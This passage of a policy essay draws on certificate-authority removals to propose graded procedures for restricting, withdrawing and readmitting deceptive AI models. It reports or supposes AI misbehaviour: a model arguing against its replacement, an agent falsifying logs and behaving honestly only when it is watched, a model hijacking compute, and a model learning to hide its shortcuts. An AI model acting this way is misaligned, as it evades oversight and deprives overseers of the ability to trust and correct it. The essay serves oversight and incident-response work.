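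A site such as Hugging Face could stop offering the model's files, and large cloud companies could refuse to run them. This would considerably reduce ordinary use, because most people lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, but it would not affect private copies. A cloud company could compare hashes to find known copies, but changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. Altered copies are common because many users retrain or compress models for legitimate reasons.

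A developer can lose the ability to shut down a model even without publishing its weights. Anthropic could not shut down the Claude models on the Pentagon's networks, so the Pentagon had to remove them itself. Unlike the many users who may hold copies of a model with published weights, the Pentagon was a single customer that could order its staff to find and delete its copies.

Open weights also have advantages. Outsiders can examine such a model without the developer's permission, which makes it easier to check an accusation of deception. Users cannot lose the model overnight, as GPT-4o's users did. However, if someone discovers a serious fault after release, the developer can warn people and offer a corrected version but has to rely on them to switch.

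### Who can appeal: the developer, the customer or the model

The developer has the clearest right to appeal in the United States and the EU. It knows the model best and loses revenue if the model is withdrawn, so it has both the knowledge and the incentive to contest weak evidence. But when a developer retires its own model, there is no outside decision to appeal, and people who disagree can only try to persuade the company.

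Customers often bear much of the cost of a withdrawal but have few formal rights. None of Anthropic's customers was a party to the D.C. Circuit case. Trade groups, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google submitted arguments as friends of the court, so judges may consider their views but don't have to rule on them. In the EU, Article 89 lets companies that build products on a model complain that its developer has broken the rules. If the Commission withdrew the model, a customer that wanted to challenge the decision would have to show that it was directly and individually affected, which is difficult for one customer among thousands.

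Customers who can't take part in the process depend on the developer to describe their interests, as Symantec did when it argued that its customers needed more time. The developer can exaggerate those interests. A regulator could ask customers directly how long they need, but it should use their answers to set the timetable, not to judge whether the model is honest.

No court or regulator recognises an AI model as a party that can appeal. Anthropic went further than the law requires in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025. It promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about future models, but did not promise to follow them. It also promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, with few exceptions.

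In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both requests. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, the company kept it available to paying users and gave it a blog, because the model had expressed interest in continuing to share its thoughts.

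Anthropic gave several reasons for the policy, including safety and the possibility that models have welfare that matters. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being replaced, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. A legitimate way to object might make such misbehaviour less likely, though probably only if the model expects its objection to make a difference.

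Interviewing a model is harder when the developer suspects it of deception. A deceptive model and a wrongly accused one would both have reason to deny the charge, so a denial alone is almost worthless as evidence. If an objection could delay the shutdown, a deceptive model would also gain time. The developer can avoid this by restricting the model before interviewing it in isolation. If the model then identifies an overlooked log or a faulty test, that would be worth checking, whatever the model's motives.

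Keeping the weights also makes a mistaken shutdown easier to correct. A developer can restore an archived model years later exactly as it was, whereas a bankrupt certificate authority such as DigiNotar could not easily return. But someone could steal the archived weights or run them without permission, so the developer of a model withdrawn for deception would need to guard the files closely and record every use.

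## A procedure for AI models drawn from these cases

The removals so far differ in how strong the evidence was, how quickly trust ended, who relied on the removed party and what chance it had to object.

| Case | Main evidence | Staging | Who depended on it | Reply or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Forged certificates in use, and logs the intruder could alter | Immediate | The Dutch government and its computer systems | No review of the browser makers' decisions |
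| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Timestamps from public logs, and patterns in dates | Cutoff, then full removal 15 months later | Too many websites to list | Answers to each allegation, but no outside review |
| Symantec, 2017 | Public logs and Symantec's own documents | Steps over about 15 months | Much of the web, and devices that accepted only its roots | Written replies that changed some findings |
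| DarkMatter, 2019 | Press reports | Refusal, plus a block on existing intermediates | More than 275 websites | A Mozilla committee, which rejected the appeal |
| TrustCor, 2022 | Spyware in an app, company records and TrustCor's own answers | Cutoff, with removal later | Few websites | Two weeks to answer questions |
| Entrust, 2024 | Its own incident reports and broken promises | Cutoff after four months' notice | Banks, large companies and public bodies | A written report to Mozilla |
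| eMudhra, 2026 | Signatures made with its guessable keys | Same-day block, then a cutoff for a second root | Almost nobody at first, then universities | Questions and answers in public |
| OpenAI's research model, 2026 | The agents' logs and written reasoning | Shutdown over ten days | A few OpenAI employees | None, since OpenAI decided alone |
| Claude in the US government, 2026 | A contract dispute, with no claim that Claude deceived anyone | Days at many agencies, months at the Pentagon | Agencies and military contractors | Two courts, which disagreed |

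The speed of a removal depended more on the danger of waiting than on the strength of the proof. Mozilla had cryptographic proof against WoSign but knew of no attack in progress, so it allowed fifteen months. Nobody established how many certificates the DigiNotar intruder had forged, but browser makers acted within days because someone was using one of them to intercept people's email. DarkMatter is an exception, because Mozilla blocked its intermediates on weak evidence and without a known attack.

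Widely used parties usually got more time, but they were still distrusted in the end. Symantec's customers had more than a year to move, while DigiNotar's had almost no time, even though they included a government.

Replies changed the details of a case more often than its outcome. Mozilla cleared WoSign of one allegation and dropped two of those against Symantec, but still acted against both. Anthropic is the only party in the table that persuaded an outside judge, but another court ruled against it. No CA in the table is known to have regained its place.

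### How much evidence each step needs

A simple rule can explain much of this pattern. A decision-maker should take a step against a model when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the model is deceptive, *H* is the harm the step would prevent if it is, and *C* is the loss the step causes whether or not the model is deceptive. Dividing both sides by *H* gives the lowest probability that justifies the step, *C*/*H*.

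Suppose 40,000 firms use a model, and its developer suspects that it falsifies its logs. The developer makes these estimates for the next few weeks:

| Step | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is deceptive | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add monitoring | $1 million | $50 million | 2% |
| Withdraw high-risk permissions | $10 million | $300 million | 3.3% |
| Remove the model, having done nothing else | $150 million | $500 million | 30% |
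| Remove the model after withdrawing high-risk permissions | $140 million more | $200 million more | 70% |

At a probability of 5%, the developer should withdraw the risky permissions, even though the model would be innocent 19 times out of 20. Removing the model needs much stronger evidence. Removal looks worthwhile at 30% if the only alternative is doing nothing, but withdrawing permissions already prevents most of the harm. Removal would then cost another $140 million and could prevent only the remaining $200 million of harm, so it would need a probability of 70%. In the earlier example of testing for schemers, one failed test gave a probability of 23% and two independent failures gave 90%. On these figures, one failure would justify withdrawing permissions and two would justify removal.

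The result depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If a deceptive model could do $50 billion of damage, a 0.3% chance of that damage would justify spending $150 million to remove the model. Mozilla's refusal of DarkMatter's roots fits this reasoning, since the possible harm was huge and the refusal caused Firefox users very little trouble.

These estimates will be rough, and a developer may skew them to protect a profitable model. The developer loses revenue if it removes the model, while its customers and third parties suffer much of the harm if it delays. It should therefore count losses and harms to everyone, and write down its thresholds before it has a particular model to defend.

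### Plans that already exist

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed an early version of this graded approach for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They listed five kinds of restriction that a developer can impose after releasing a model:

- Limits on users, such as keeping access only for approved customers.
- Limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour.
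- Limits on capabilities, such as stopping the model from setting its own sub-goals.
- Limits on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes work.
- Shutdown, which can mean taking the model off the market or deleting it.

They recommended a low threshold for gentle steps and a high one for shutdown, and divided the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. To prepare, they advised developers to agree on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, with any customer whose service could hurt people if it stopped. Contracts that guarantee a minimum level of service should make exceptions for emergencies, so that developers don't bring back a dangerous model too soon to avoid a breach.

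In one invented scenario, a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. The head of the security team shuts it down while the chief executive is asleep. The company then holds back earlier versions until it knows whether they could do the same. This plan works only if the developer controls access to the model, so it wouldn't work for weights that people have downloaded.

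Tech Policy Press (2024) criticized the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for still lacking clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. The three companies' current frameworks go further, but they focus on what a model can do and cover much less of what happens after it deceives someone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers misaligned models, whose aims differ from those their developer intended. If Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally could pose a much greater risk of this kind than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to continue developing or deploying the model. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations that depend on its competitors. In other situations, it would "strongly consider"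 a pause.

That is weaker than the policy's first version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in that version Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument about halting all development, but it applies less well to withdrawing one model that has already deceived people, because the developer can often offer another. Anthropic's separate plan for complying with California law covers its response to safety incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

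OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Under its incident plan, staff judge an incident's severity, contain it, find the root cause and report it where the law requires. The framework does not specify which permissions a deceptive model would lose. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, but a less capable model can also deceive people.

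OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after the July break-ins and added monitoring that takes about 20% more computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In July the full shutdown took ten days, partly because OpenAI was still finding copies of the model, so a fast shutdown mechanism helps only if the company knows where every copy is running.

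Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that might be able to get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind periodically reassesses the risk. If it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It may also revise its assessment after an incident. The framework leaves decisions to "the appropriate governance function". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

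None of the three frameworks specifies how much evidence of deception would lead to a withdrawal, or what a withdrawn model would have to do to return. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) provides a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5 that could help set the threshold for evidence. Level 1 means that warning signs have appeared only in research, level 3 means a consistent pattern across several real deployments, and level 4 includes strategic concealment and measurable harm. The scale is designed to track the general risk of losing control of AI and has no sanctions attached, but a developer could decide in advance which restriction each level would trigger.

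### The first day of an invented case

Suppose the developer with 40,000 customers sells an agent that writes code, pays invoices and logs its work. The developer runs the agent on its own servers. At 09:00 on a Monday, a payroll company reports that the agent logged a successful backup that never took place. A record signed by the company's storage system shows that the backup failed and that the agent received the error message.

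**Containment (09:00 to 10:00).** The developer's duty officer checks the signature and finds the same mismatch at two other firms. A faulty logging tool could explain all three, so the officer puts the probability of deception at 10%. Because that is well above the 3.3% threshold, the officer withdraws the agent's high-risk permissions at every firm, using authority that the company granted in advance. The agent can no longer write to its own logs, change access rights or approve other models' work, and a person must approve each payment. A separate program now records the agent's actions.

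**From 10:00 to 13:00, staff preserve the evidence.** They suspend automatic deletion and copy the agent's logs, written reasoning, instructions and exact weights. An outside organisation timestamps hashes of the files. Nobody retrains or patches the original, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence. At OpenAI in July, rebuilding a server also erased the agents' message board. Staff avoid using the suspect agent or closely related models to analyse the evidence. If they do use them, they check the results by hand.

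**Notice (11:00 to 21:00).** O'Brien and colleagues recommend contacting safety-critical customers first. The developer phones 300 hospitals, power companies and emergency services to check that their fallbacks work. It then writes to the 5,000 firms that let the agent act without approval, and to everyone else by evening. In each notice, the developer states what it knows, which permissions have changed, which past work is in doubt and when it will send the next update. It also asks firms to keep their own records, which may be the best evidence of what the agent did. The developer publishes the notice that evening, well within the 72 hours a CA has to make a first disclosure.

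The developer also tells regulators. California's usual 15-day deadline falls to 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. If a hospital relied on a false log, the developer should assume the shorter deadline applies.

### The following weeks

Over the next three days, investigators compare 3,000 randomly chosen tasks with records from systems the agent could not alter. They find 60 false logs, or 2%, nearly all for tasks that had failed. The investigators then give copies of the agent similar tasks, telling some of them that the reviewer will also see the storage system's own record. Those copies report their failures honestly, while the others continue to falsify their logs. A faulty logging tool would not produce that difference, so the investigators raise their estimate of the probability of deception to 85%.

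This is above the 70% needed for removal. On day 4 the developer announces that the agent will lose its remaining permissions in order of risk:

| Work | Rule in the meantime | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| Editing logs, changing access rights, approving other models' work | No use at all | Day 1 |
| Paying invoices and running code on live systems | A person approves each action | Day 14 |
| Writing code | A person reviews it, and no new projects start | Day 28 |
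| Drafting and summarising text | No new customers | Day 45 |

The last date depends on how fast other suppliers can take on the firms. If they can take 1,000 a day, moving all 40,000 takes 40 days. Safety-critical firms go first. The developer can make the move easier by letting customers connect a rival's model through the same interface. The developer should not restore the agent's previous version, which may have falsified logs too. Firms that can't meet a deadline can ask for an extension, but only for work that a person checks.

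**Review.** The people who ordered the removal should not judge whether it was right. A panel of three outsiders starts work on day 5, with access to the full evidence and the power to question staff. The developer's engineers can challenge the finding, and customers can challenge the timetable. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports would suit such a panel, although Anthropic does not apply them to withdrawals. The rules exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with someone there, and they call for public comments within 30 days.

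The restrictions stay in place during the review, because otherwise an appeal would give a deceptive agent more time to do harm. The panel can shorten, extend or cancel them, and it publishes its reasons by day 35, whereas DarkMatter waited more than seven months for an answer. Day 35 is ten days before the last uses end, so a successful appeal could still spare many firms from having to switch.

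**Readmission.** The developer can apply to bring back a corrected version under conditions it announced on day 4:

1. It explains how training produced the falsified logs, and the panel finds the explanation convincing.
2. It retrains the agent and repeats the situations in which the old version falsified its logs.
3. Outsiders test the new version on situations that the developer has never seen.
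4. Permissions return in reverse order, starting with drafting text, and each stage lasts at least three months.
5. Independent systems keep recording the agent's work, and one confirmed falsification ends the process.

OpenAI has tried something like the second condition. Before redeploying a model internally, it replayed a small set of cases in which the model had pursued misaligned actions, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This is good evidence about the monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model had become honest. A retrained agent may also have memorized the old cases, so outsiders should supply new ones.

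To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one log in 10,000 is still false, the developer would need about 30,000 checked tasks without a single false log. Software can do most of this checking. The result is convincing only if the agent cannot tell which tasks will be checked, and for some models no test may be convincing enough. O'Brien and colleagues argue for an extremely high bar for returning to use any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

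### Where the comparison with certificates breaks down

A certificate does not change after a CA signs it, so when Google set a cutoff for Entrust, the older certificates remained as sound as before, and their number fell as they expired. A model, however, does something new each time someone uses it. If the agent carries out a million tasks a day and misreports 2% of them, it produces 20,000 false reports a day, and refusing new customers does not reduce that number.

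A cutoff date is still useful for work the agent has already finished. Code it wrote last year does not change, so firms can keep running it while they recheck it. If customers continue to use the agent, the developer has to limit what it may do, which is why most of the deadlines in the invented case apply to existing customers as well as new ones.

Related models are harder to deal with than related companies were. Mozilla could trace WoSign's purchase of StartCom through company registers and treat the two as one. A developer knows which of its models share data, weights or graders, but not which of these shared components passed on the fault. The developer can start with the cost rule. If a sibling of the agent has a 40% chance of sharing its fault, the probability that the sibling is deceptive is 0.85 × 0.40, or 34%. With similar costs, that would justify withdrawing the sibling's high-risk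 permissions but not removing it. Testing the sibling in the same situations could soon show whether it shares the fault.

The developer should also find out whether the old model wrote training code, produced training data or graded answers for its successor. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems inside a developer could manipulate how later models are trained and the evidence used to judge their safety. Cross-signing of certificates is a partial parallel, but anyone who looks for a cross-signature can see it, which may not be true of a model's influence on its successor.

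The comparison is weakest on penalties. A CA's managers know they could lose the business, and they can change how it operates to avoid that. A model has no revenue to lose and may have no memory of what happened to an earlier model. If it learns that developers shut down models they catch lying, it might become more honest or better at hiding its lies. Google's small training run, in which a model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, is a reason to worry about the second possibility.

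Removing a deceptive model protects the people who would have relied on it, even if it deters no other model. Any deterrence has to work mainly on the developer, which chooses how to train and test its models. But a developer that expects the same penalty for reporting a deception as for hiding it has a reason to hide it. Comodo reported its forged certificates at once and kept its place in the root stores, while DigiNotar hid its forged certificates, was removed from the root stores and went bankrupt. A regulator or large customer could remove the deceptive model in either case and reserve the heaviest penalties for developers that conceal what they found.
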